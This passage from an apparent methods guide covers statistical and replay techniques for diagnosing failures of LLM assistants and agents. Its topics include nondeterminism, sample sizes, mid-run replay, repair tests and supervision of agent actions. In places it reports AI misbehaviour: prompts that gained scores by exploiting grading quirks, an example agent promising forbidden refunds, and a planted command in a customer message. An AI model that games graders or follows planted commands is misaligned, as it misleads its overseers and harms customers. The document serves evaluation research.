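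Chen and colleagues had a second judge model regrade 200 of their replies. The two judges agreed on 92.5% of them, and in 14 of the 15 disagreements the original judge marked a correction and the second did not. The original judge's absolute correction rates are therefore probably somewhat high. Chen and colleagues report agreement for each model under test, but agreement for each source would better show whether the original judge's leniency affected the comparison.

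The choice of which outcome to measure can matter more than the grader's accuracy. Qwen gave the correct final answer in 76.7% of the maths tasks when it was only asked to check its work, and in 80.0% when the claim also appeared as a memory. Changing the source made the model much more likely to point out the mistake but had little effect on whether it got the answer right.

Researchers should also run the conditions they compare at the same time. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment, the correction rate rose from 16.7% to 30% without an added copy and from 70% to 80% with the memory tag. The gain from the tag barely changed, at 53 percentage points in the first batch and 50 in the second. Comparing the first batch's baseline with the second batch's tag result would have given a gain of 63 points.

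## How many repetitions a causal claim needs

The most common mistake in diagnosing a failure is to credit a change because one run failed before it and one run succeeded after it. If the hypothetical shop's assistant fails on a certain ticket 30% of the time, rerunning that ticket without changing anything will succeed 70% of the time. The probability of n successes in a row without any real improvement is 0.7ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at nine successes (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). For a ticket that fails 15% of the time, reaching that threshold takes 19 successes in a row.

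Some systems make this mistake automatically when they write new instructions for an agent, run it, and keep whichever version scores higher. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection on 100 sets of instructions whose true quality they had estimated from many runs. When a system compared two sets using one run each, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Judge models that read the transcripts did no better.

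### Why identical runs differ

One reason is the random choice of tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. If the model gives token i a score yᵢ, then at temperature T

P(token i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. At temperature zero, the same input should therefore always produce the same output.

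A model run at temperature zero often doesn't give the same output each time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks at temperature zero. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. When they ran one of the models on their own hardware without the usual optimisations for speed, the variation disappeared.

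Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds up the numbers for each request. The server's load can therefore slightly change the tokens' scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one ranks first.

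The lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were the same.

A small difference between runs can decide whether an agent succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero on the same bug-fixing task. The agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, and then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

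Bjarnason and colleagues ran 500 tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten rounds, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread. Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on two attempts at the same expense claim.

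Tools and the environment also add variation. A tool may fail at random, and a website may change between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a hosted model's version, load and request routing can also change without notice.

Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, tested whether long-term memory helped a team of agents. They always ran the version with memory first, during several days in which their servers became about 3.5 times slower. The agents gave up on 20 questions without memory and one with it, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the memory or the order was responsible. Alternating between the two versions would have avoided this problem.

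### What deterministic software can do

vLLM and SGLang, the two widely used programs for running open models, now have deterministic modes. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in SGLang's normal mode, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. The deterministic modes prevent most such changes, but they took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token in the paper's tests. The paper's own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long.

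The existing deterministic modes can also fail. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, varied how a server grouped, split and cached its requests. With Gemma 3 4B, each of the four deterministic configurations they tested sometimes produced different token scores for the same text. Their own system, designed around a formal proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons.

Developers who use a hosted model usually can't choose to make its output deterministic. Providers have a reason not to offer that option, since *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring determinism could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. Some hosted models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

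One run would not be enough even if the model always gave the same reply to the same text. Deleting a line changes the text, and the reply to the new text is again only one of many that the model could have given.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If the assistant promises a forbidden refund in 40% of ordinary runs on some ticket, it may do so almost always or almost never at temperature zero, and the shop couldn't learn from either result how often customers get that promise. Lowering the temperature can also change the average. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

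### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shop tests the line "always leave the customer satisfied" on only 200 of its tickets (the figures are invented, as before). The assistant fails 30 times with the line and 12 times without it, so the estimated effect is again 9 percentage points. The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary if the shop repeated the experiment. With n runs per condition and failure rates p₁ and p₂, it is

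SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.06 × 0.94/200] ≈ 0.030

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 to 15 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 95% of experiments. The line very probably matters, but it could account for anywhere from a fifth of the failures to nearly all of them. With 1,000 runs per condition, the interval narrows to between 6 and 12 points.

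An interval is just as important when an experiment finds no effect. Failures stayed at 150 in 1,000 runs after the stored notes were removed, but the interval around this zero difference extends about 3 points in each direction, so the notes could still cause a small share of the failures. Son and colleagues found that memory raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 4.6. They conclude that a gain of more than about 4.6 points is unlikely, not that memory has no effect.

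The shop can work out the required number of runs in advance. Power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Detecting a drop from 15% to 6% takes about 181 runs per condition. An effect half as large, from 15% to 10.5%, takes about 860.

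Small experiments can easily mislead. With 20 runs per condition, the shop might see three failures with the line and one without it. Even if removing the line had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop of at least two failures about a quarter of the time.

### Comparing results ticket by ticket

The calculation above treats the two conditions as if they used different tickets. If they use the same ones, the shop can compare the results for each ticket. Suppose the 200 tickets turn out like this:

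| | Fails without the line | Succeeds without the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails with the line** | 8 | 22 |
| **Succeeds with the line** | 4 | 166 |

Only the 26 tickets whose outcome changed contain information about the effect. If the line made no difference, about half of them should have changed in each direction. A split as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments.

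Pairing helps because some tickets are hard under both conditions. As Miller shows, the variance of the difference between two sets of scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the same tickets tend to fail in both conditions. Subtracting it narrows the interval, here from 3.1–14.9 points to 4.2–13.8.

The gain is greater if the shop also runs each ticket several times and averages the results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

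### More runs or more tickets

Averaging has a limit. If Var(x) is the variation in failure rates between tickets, σ² the average variance from chance within a ticket, n the number of tickets and K the number of runs on each, then the variance of the measured failure rate is

[Var(x) + σ²/K] / n

More runs per ticket reduce only the variance that comes from differences between runs of the same ticket, while more tickets also reduce the variance that comes from differences between tickets. In Miller's example, where the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. Adding more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

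It would be a mistake to count all n × K runs as independent evidence. Suppose the shop runs 20 tickets ten times each. If outcomes on the same ticket have a correlation of 0.5, its 200 runs give only as much information about the overall failure rate as

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

runs on separate tickets. Related tickets cause the same problem, for example when 15 customers complain about one late delivery. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times as large as one that treated every question as independent.

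Clustered standard errors account for this by treating related runs as a group. An easy alternative is to analyze only one number per ticket, the difference between its failure rates with and without the line. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly handles paraphrases of the same question by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

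Runs can also influence one another directly. Son and colleagues discovered that their agents had been storing their reasoning and retrieving it when a test was repeated. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored record. On one dataset, scores rose with each repetition in all six groups of runs that they checked. Clearing the memory between runs removed this advantage, and one score fell from 0.29 to 0.23. If the shop's assistant writes notes about customers, the shop must restore the original notes before each run.

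### Testing many components

Ablations can produce chance findings, just as searches through many log fields do. If the shop removes each of 20 lines of instructions in turn and none of them matters, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tests are independent). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The split of 22 tickets to 4 would still be significant at this stricter threshold.

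Even with a corrected threshold, the estimate for the line with the largest measured effect will tend to be too high, because some of that effect is probably luck. Zeng and colleagues found that choosing the best of 100 sets of instructions for each task appeared to raise an agent's success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. But if all 100 sets had been equally good, chance would still have produced all but about 3 points of that rise.

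As with a suspicious log field, the best remedy is to test the line alone on fresh tickets. The shop then needs no correction, and the luck that made the line stand out doesn't affect the new estimate. Recent tickets are preferable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's agents tuned their flight-delay programs on data from 2005 and 2006, and only a third of the improvement remained on flights from 2007.

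Fresh tasks don't help if the grading is wrong. Zeng and colleagues studied large reported gains from automatically written instructions and found that adding one sentence to the original instructions usually reproduced about 90% of the gain. The sentence often exploited a quirk of the grading, such as a program that accepted only one answer format. When they fixed the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The original gains were large enough to show up reliably, so repeating the tests would only have reproduced them.

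### What the repetitions cover

The claim an experiment supports depends on what the investigator varies:

| What the shop runs | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| One ticket many times | The line raises the failure rate on this ticket |
| Many tickets | The line raises the failure rate on tickets of this kind |
| Many tickets with several similar lines | Instructions to please customers raise the failure rate |
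| Many tickets with several models | The effect is not peculiar to one model |

Rerunning the ticket from Tuesday's incident 200 times, for example, reveals little about next week's tickets. Similarly, a claim about instructions to please customers needs several examples of such instructions. If the shop tries five wordings on 200 tickets each, the claim can't be much more certain than five examples allow, even with 1,000 runs.

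Ignoring this kind of variation can produce false confidence. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations that use a judge model and found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. Adding data made the confidence intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around a result that still depended on one judge and one prompt.

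Causal claims about changes that involve training need repeated training runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that an early draft drew a conclusion from one trained model, which clicked a certain button in none of 14 tests. Five repetitions of the same training produced models with click rates from 0% to 86%. More tests of the first model would not have revealed this variation between training runs.

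An effect may also differ between systems. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka switched three coding agents to a larger model, one agent improved more than twice as much as the others. A team that plans to change its model should therefore repeat the ablation on the new model.

### Keeping the cost down

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical agent on their benchmark, detecting a 2-point improvement requires running each version about nine times on all 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per version. Detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36 rounds. On Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's single task, distinguishing between agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. With three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

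One way to save money is to repeat only the unchanged system. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unchanged agent three times to measure how much its results varied, then compared single runs of most modified versions against that variation. This assumes that the modifications don't change the variation, which the study checked by repeating nine of the modified versions. Three runs also give only a rough measure, since the true spread could be anywhere from half to six times the measured one if results follow a normal distribution.

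A design like this can still be useful for screening. The shop could test all 20 lines of its instructions on a few dozen tickets each, then use most of its runs to test the two or three most suspicious lines. It should set the number of runs in the second stage beforehand. If it adds runs until the result is significant, it will too often find an effect where none exists.

Sometimes the shop doesn't need to know the cause. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that three attempts were too few to rank the agents reliably, but that choosing the best rule-following attempt of the three reliably gave a better program.

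### Very rare failures

If the assistant doesn't fail in n logged runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n, or about 3% after 100 runs. Measuring the effect of a change takes many more runs. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, for example, takes about 4,700 runs per condition.

The most practical solution is to test where failures are common. The assistant fails on 30% of tickets about disputed charges. If removing the line lowers this to 12%, about 80 runs per condition are enough to detect the change, compared with 181 for a mixture of all tickets, but the result applies only to disputed charges. For a failure that affects one run in 10,000, the shop can start with the exact context of a known incident. The assistant may fail much more often on that ticket than on others, which would make an experiment feasible.

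Grading also becomes harder. If 0.5% of replies are real failures and a judge model wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones, about two thirds of the flagged replies will be false alarms, even if the judge catches every real failure. A person should check every flagged reply when the rates are this low.

Some rare failures depend on a single choice, such as whether the assistant calls the refund tool. If the model's provider reveals token probabilities, the shop can read the probability of that choice directly. It could then see a change from 0.4% to 0.1% without thousands of runs. Miller recommends this method for answers the model gives immediately. It doesn't work as well when the model reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning, which differs from run to run.

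## Restarting an agent from the middle of a failed run

The hypothetical shop can rerun a ticket as often as it likes because its assistant reads one context and writes one reply. An agent that takes 60 steps is harder to test. If it words a search differently at step 2, it gets different results, opens different pages and may never face the decision at step 40 that went wrong the first time. If the rerun succeeds, that doesn't show which step caused the original failure, because nearly all of them changed.

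In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often they could reproduce the failures in 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems, mostly on web tasks. Rerunning a task from the start at temperature zero reproduced the original failure 68% of the time. Reconstructing the run up to a chosen step and continuing from there reproduced it 81% of the time.

A mid-run replay has six steps:

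1. Save the agent's history and the state of its environment, such as files and databases, as the run proceeds.
2. Restore everything to the moment before the suspected step.
3. Change one thing, such as the agent's action, a tool's result or part of the history.
4. Let the agent continue on its own, many times.
5. Continue equally often from the same point with nothing changed.
6. Compare the failure rates.

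The design follows Lewis's condition that the past stays fixed up to the supposed cause. An investigator can restore the past by loading a saved copy or replaying the recorded steps. Luan and colleagues replay the steps by restarting the agents' software and answering each request to a model or tool with the recorded result, provided that the request matches the record. From the chosen step onwards, models and tools respond live.

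Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used the full design to grade diagnoses. Small models worked in a simulated back office of an online retailer, on tasks such as compensating customers for late deliveries. Thirteen models then read 62 of the failed runs, and each proposed one replacement action at one step of each run. The score for a proposal was

repair effect = (share of 5 continuations that succeed with the new action) − (share of 5 that succeed with the original action)

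The best model, Grok 4.7, achieved an average repair effect of 51 percentage points, although its lead over the others could be chance.

The second term in the formula is an unedited replay, which must start from the same step as the edited one. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred in at least four of five replays from the agent's first irreversible action. Yet unedited replays from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time. Part of the gap comes from selecting runs this way. A later restart can also preserve the agent's correct work and give it another chance at the step it got wrong.

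### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* treats a run as a causal model. Each action depends on the state before it, each state depends on the earlier actions and tool results, and the outcome depends on the whole run. An investigator can intervene at any step in five ways:

| Intervention | Example for a support agent |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action | The model chooses again from the same state |
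| Force an action | The agent checks the refund policy instead of issuing a refund |
| Replace a tool's result | The order search returns the correct order |
| Edit the history | A planted command disappears from the customer's message |
| Switch the model | A different model takes over from this step |

After each intervention, the agent continues from the same point several times, which gives a failure rate for that intervention. Shah's method for finding the responsible step is based on redrawing the action. Redrawing adds no information and corrects nothing, so it tests only whether the choice at that step mattered.

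The difficulty is that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose the shop builds an agent that handles disputed charges in five steps (the figures are invented). In one run it plans a forbidden refund and then promises it to the customer. The shop restarts that run 200 times from each step:

| Restart from | Failures in 200 continuations |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60 (30%) |
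| 2. Search the help pages | 60 (30%) |
| 3. Write a plan | 70 (35%) |
| 4. Draft the reply | 190 (95%) |
| 5. Send the reply | 200 (100%) |

When the agent restarts from step 1, where it looks up the order, 70% of continuations succeed, which is more than when it restarts from step 3. But the agent had already looked up the right order in the failed run. Restarting from step 1 helps because the agent also writes a new plan when it reaches step 3. Choosing the step with the largest effect would therefore wrongly blame the order lookup.

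Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. After this "point of commitment", resampling no longer rescues the run.

Even for the same agent, the step the rule chooses can depend on how many continuations the shop runs. Shah uses a bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed outcomes. In its simplest form, the interval excludes zero only if about four or more continuations succeed. With 20 continuations from each step, redrawing the draft at step 4 would rescue about one, so the rule would almost always choose the plan at step 3. With 200, it would rescue about ten, and the rule would choose step 4.

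Grading errors can shift the diagnosis to an even later step. If the shop's grader misses 10% of failures, it will report about 20 false successes among the 200 continuations from step 5, and the rule will identify sending the reply as the step at fault. Shah recommends grading by fixed rules rather than with a judge model when the result has to be trustworthy.

The shop could make the rule more stable by deciding in advance how many continuations to run and how large an effect must be to count. It could also compare neighbouring restart points. Let fₖ be the failure rate when the agent redoes everything from step k. Then

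contribution of step k = fₖ₊₁ − fₖ

The first term keeps the original action at step k, and the second redraws it. The difference between them is how much the original action raised the failure rate compared with what the agent usually does at that point. For the five steps in the table, the contributions are 0, 5, 60, 5 and 0 points, with the plan contributing the most. Running more continuations would make these estimates more precise without systematically favouring later steps.

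*Before the Fall* compares the failure rate from partway through a run with the rate from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small open models, 13 had a point by which failure had become substantially more likely. Another five were likely to fail from the start, so their failures can't be attributed to a single step. The remaining seven gave unstable results.

Shah tested Causal Agent Replay on artificial causal models with a known answer, and it correctly identified the second of three steps as the decisive one. This is a useful check of the calculations, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents, which may take dozens of steps. The system has a second method, based on Shapley values, for failures that several steps cause together.

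### Testing a diagnosis with a repair

Redrawing a step doesn't test any particular explanation of what was wrong with it. Several systems therefore replace the suspected step with a correction.

DoVer, a system by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, tests a judge model's diagnosis of each attempt within a failed run. It edits the lead agent's plan or its instructions to another agent, then continues the run from that point three times. The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on both sets of Who&When tasks, 27.5% on the easiest questions from GAIA (a test for general assistants), and 49.0% on GSMPlus maths problems.

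DoVer can also reject a diagnosis. On the first three sets of tasks, it tested 234 diagnoses:

| Verdict | Diagnoses | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | At least two of three runs succeeded |
| Partially validated | 16 | The agents followed the edit and made clear progress |
| Refuted | 46 | The agents followed the edit but made little or no progress |
| Inconclusive | 123 | All other cases |

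In one refuted case, the model blamed an agent for failing to find a data file that the agent had already opened. Telling the agent to open the file did not help. Cases were often inconclusive because an agent could not carry out the edit. One agent had to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do this. After the researchers added such a tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

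The success rates are not compared with those of unedited replays, so some runs may have succeeded because they were rerun rather than because the edit fixed them. If 40% of the failed maths runs would have succeeded when replayed unedited, the edits would account for only about 9 of the 49 percentage points, and a useless edit would meet the standard for a validated diagnosis 35% of the time.

REFLECT, by Lin and colleagues, diagnoses silent failures, in which the agent gives a wrong answer without any error message. A model proposes a faulty step, REFLECT replays the run from that step with a repair message added, and the model revises its diagnosis after seeing whether the outcome changed. On four benchmarks, REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same diagnosing model.

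The placebo and wrong-step repairs make this design stronger than DoVer's. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues ran the real repairs at temperature 0 and these controls at 0.2, so the conditions differed in temperature as well as in the repair. Lin and colleagues also did not measure whether the restored runs matched the originals.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three corrections at each step and labels the step a cause if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) on maths, programming, question answering and medical browsing tasks. One success in three attempts is a weak criterion. If continuations from a harmless step succeed 20% of the time whatever the agent does there, the step has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of being labelled a cause.

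Not all of these repairs were real successes, either. For the 181 repairs on question answering and browsing tasks, a language model predicted the outcome instead of the agent continuing the run. A manual check of samples found that about nine in ten of these predictions were right. The model that wrote the corrections had also seen the correct final answer. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate on the question answering tasks by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%, so most of those corrections may have worked by passing on information about the answer.

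*AgenTracer* uses replay to create training data for a diagnostic model. An analyser that knows the solution corrects each step of a failed run in turn, and the earliest step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the error. *AgenTracer* also plants errors in successful runs, and the two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled failures. Feedback from the trained model improved the performance of existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

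The search continues the run only once after each correction and includes no unedited replays, which biases the labels towards early steps. If unedited continuations succeed 10% of the time, the search has a 52% chance of stopping within the first seven steps even if none contains a mistake. A model trained on such labels would learn the same bias.

### Why a successful repair can miss the cause

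Even a repair that works every time may not identify what went wrong. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would rescue the run, and so would correcting the amount at step 40, but only the first repair addresses the origin of the mistake.

One of the actual runs shows how much repairs can differ. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the run failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. For each of these repairs, four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one after an unedited replay. Two models instead had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none without the edit. Another model changed the amount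 of a refund at step 42, which made matters worse, since none of the continuations succeeded, compared with three of five without the edit.

A repair can also work because it gives the agent another attempt or some extra help. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) separated these explanations using short programs that had failed their tests. A model either rewrote the lines that the Ochiai formula marked as most suspicious, rewrote the same number of lines elsewhere, or wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Across 177 failed programs, rewriting the suspicious lines succeeded in about 4% of attempts, compared with 1% for rewriting other lines and 10% for writing a new program. The advantage of rewriting the suspicious lines over other lines was not statistically significant for any single model. A developer who tried only the suspicious lines would have seen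 some repairs succeed and might have concluded that the diagnosis was useful.

Luan and colleagues found the opposite on their longer web tasks, where one targeted repair rescued 20.15% of failures and up to three complete reruns rescued only 6.90%. This is good evidence that the repairs did more than give the agent another try. Fresh attempts may compare better with repairs on short programs because the model loses little earlier work by starting over.

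Where to restart a run depends on the question. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) studied whether false statements in coding agents' reasoning explained the defects in their code. It replayed each run until just before the agent submitted its work, corrected the false statement and asked for a revision. Restarting when the agent first made the statement could have produced entirely different code, which would have been hard to compare with the original. The late restart shows whether correcting the statement leads the agent to fix the defect, but not whether the agent would have avoided the defect if it had never made the statement.

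Some failures have no wrong action to correct. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined customer service tasks that a program grades by the final contents of a database. They looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Most of the failures contained no such change, because the agent had left something undone. If the shop's agent never checks the refund policy, an investigator could insert the check at many steps, so no single step caused the failure.

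### Checking the restored state

All these comparisons assume that the restored run is in the same state as the original was at that point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference between continuations had to come from the environment.

They saved the environment at 24 points and restored each copy five times. The saved copies were identical according to their hashes, and every restored process started with the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random sequence. The table shows at how many of the 24 points the continuations differed:

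| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| Restored copy with the live run, after also restoring the random position | 0 | 0 |

The live run had already used part of its random sequence when it was saved. The restored processes started the sequence from the beginning, so their tools failed at different moments from those in the live run. Comparing the restored processes with each other would not have revealed the problem, because they all restarted the sequence in the same way and so matched one another.

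Checking only the final result would also miss the mismatch, because the script retried each failed tool until it worked and the final grade was the same every time. A language model might try something else when a tool fails, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether the mismatch changes a model's behaviour.

How much the mismatch matters depends on the claim. To estimate a failure rate, the shop needs its tools to fail as often as before, but not at the same moments. It also needs the continuations to be independent. If five copies share a seed, a tool that fails in one may fail in all of them, so they provide less evidence than five independent runs. A claim about exactly how one recorded run would have continued requires exact replay.

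A restore can also miss other parts of the state. In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored database files, but the software kept using old data in memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the restored contents with the originals. Canale and Soulis guard against this by replaying all earlier actions and checking that every result matches the record byte for byte, which works because their simulation is deterministic.

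### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to something in its history should report two kinds of evidence. One comes from intervening on that history. The investigator restores a saved state, removes, replaces or re-attributes the suspected item, and continues the run, repeating this unless the replay is exact. A method that takes fewer resources, such as a judge model, would be acceptable if its makers had tested it on a representative set of failures whose causes were confirmed by such interventions.

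The other is a measured check of the restoration, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a replay certificate. For a claim about one exact run, it reports how often an unedited restored run matches the live one. For a claim about failure rates, it shows that restored and live runs differ by no more than a margin set in advance. The investigator should also show that the check can detect a deliberate change. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the methods above, including Causal Agent Replay, reports such a measurement.

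They admit several limits. Their own experiments do not meet the standard, and they have not run the larger study they designed to apply it. Restoring the random position removed every difference they could observe, but this does not prove that the saved state was complete. Their survey of earlier research relied on summaries that two language models classified, and the classifications differed on whether the researchers had intervened during a run for 9 of 41 papers.

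Exact replay may also be impossible with a hosted model. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model again, none of four responses matched the original, whereas a model on their own system reproduced all 34. Most developers can realistically meet only the version of the standard that concerns failure rates. Even that takes many runs, because they must show that two failure rates are nearly equal.

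### What the agent sees and what it has already done

An agent's mistake stays in its history and may also change its environment, and both can affect the rest of the run. Deleting the mistake from the history does not undo any changes to the environment.

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly marks an order as "refund approved" in the shop's system and later promises the refund. The shop continues the run from three starting points (again with invented figures):

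| History | Order in the system | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the mistake | Wrongly approved | 80% |
| Mistake deleted | Wrongly approved | 50% |
| Mistake never made | Not approved | 20% |

Let h and s be the original history and state of the environment, h′ the history without the mistake, and s′ the state that would have existed without it. The direct effect of what the agent sees is

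P(F | do(h, s)) − P(F | do(h′, s)) = 80% − 50% = 30 points

and the total effect of the mistake is

P(F | do(h, s)) − P(F | do(h′, s′)) = 80% − 20% = 60 points

The agent often still fails after the deletion because it looks up the order again and finds the approval. Editing only the history would therefore miss half of the effect. To measure the total effect, the shop must either restart the agent from before the mistake or repair both the history and the order.

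The direct effect is useful for practical questions, such as whether clearing old messages would help an agent recover. But the edited history may not match the environment. An agent that finds a refund approval it has no record of making could behave in ways that never occur in ordinary use. This problem is smaller if the shop's staff also approve refunds, because the agent would then often see approvals it did not make.

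An agent's earlier work can substantially damage its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each stage began with a correct version of the program, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Restarting a run 200 times is safe only if the agent's actions have no lasting consequences. Otherwise the shop might issue 200 refunds or send a customer 200 emails, because restoring a saved copy of the agent's history doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken.

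The usual way to avoid side effects when restarting an agent is to disconnect it from the real tools. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools that return reproducible results, and the method does not cover real tools with side effects. Luan and colleagues' method can replay recorded results up to the restart point without performing the actions again. After that point the tools are live, so the method requires resetting, isolating or restoring any outside systems that matter.

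Recorded results aren't enough to continue an edited run, because the agent may make requests it never made in the original, such as looking up a different order. The shop would need a working copy of its order system with the payment and email functions disabled. Since the shop is only checking whether the reply promises a forbidden refund, it could stop each run when the agent tries to send that reply.

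With real customers, an irreversible mistake has to be caught before the agent acts. Canale and Soulis also tested live supervision, in which a supervising model saw each refund, cancellation, email, stock change or final submission before it happened. The supervisor could replace one action per run and did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's repair effect was 45 points when it read the failed runs afterwards, but 31 points when it supervised the same runs live. It often used its one replacement early to make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards.

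## Failures with more than one cause

Removing one input at a time works well when a single input causes a failure. When two inputs are involved, it can miss both or count the same failures twice.

Suppose the hypothetical shop has shortened its refund period from 60 days to 30. The assistant's fixed instructions state the new period, but some replies still promise 60 days. Two help passages, A and B, often appear in the context when this happens. The shop reruns its tickets with both passages, with each one alone and with neither. Here are two possible sets of (invented) failure rates:

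| Passages in the context | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | 30% |
| A only | 30% | 5% |
| B only | 30% | 5% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

If passages A and B both say that customers have 60 days to ask for a refund, either one is enough to cause the failure. Removing only one leaves the failure rate at 30% because the other is still there. A developer who tested only single removals would conclude that neither passage contributes, although together they account for 25 of those 30 percentage points.

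If A says that refunds have the same deadline as exchanges, which used to be true, and B correctly gives the exchange deadline as 60 days, the assistant has to combine both to reach the wrong answer. Removing either one now lowers the failure rate by 25 points. The two effects add up to 50 points, twice the true total and more than the failure rate itself.

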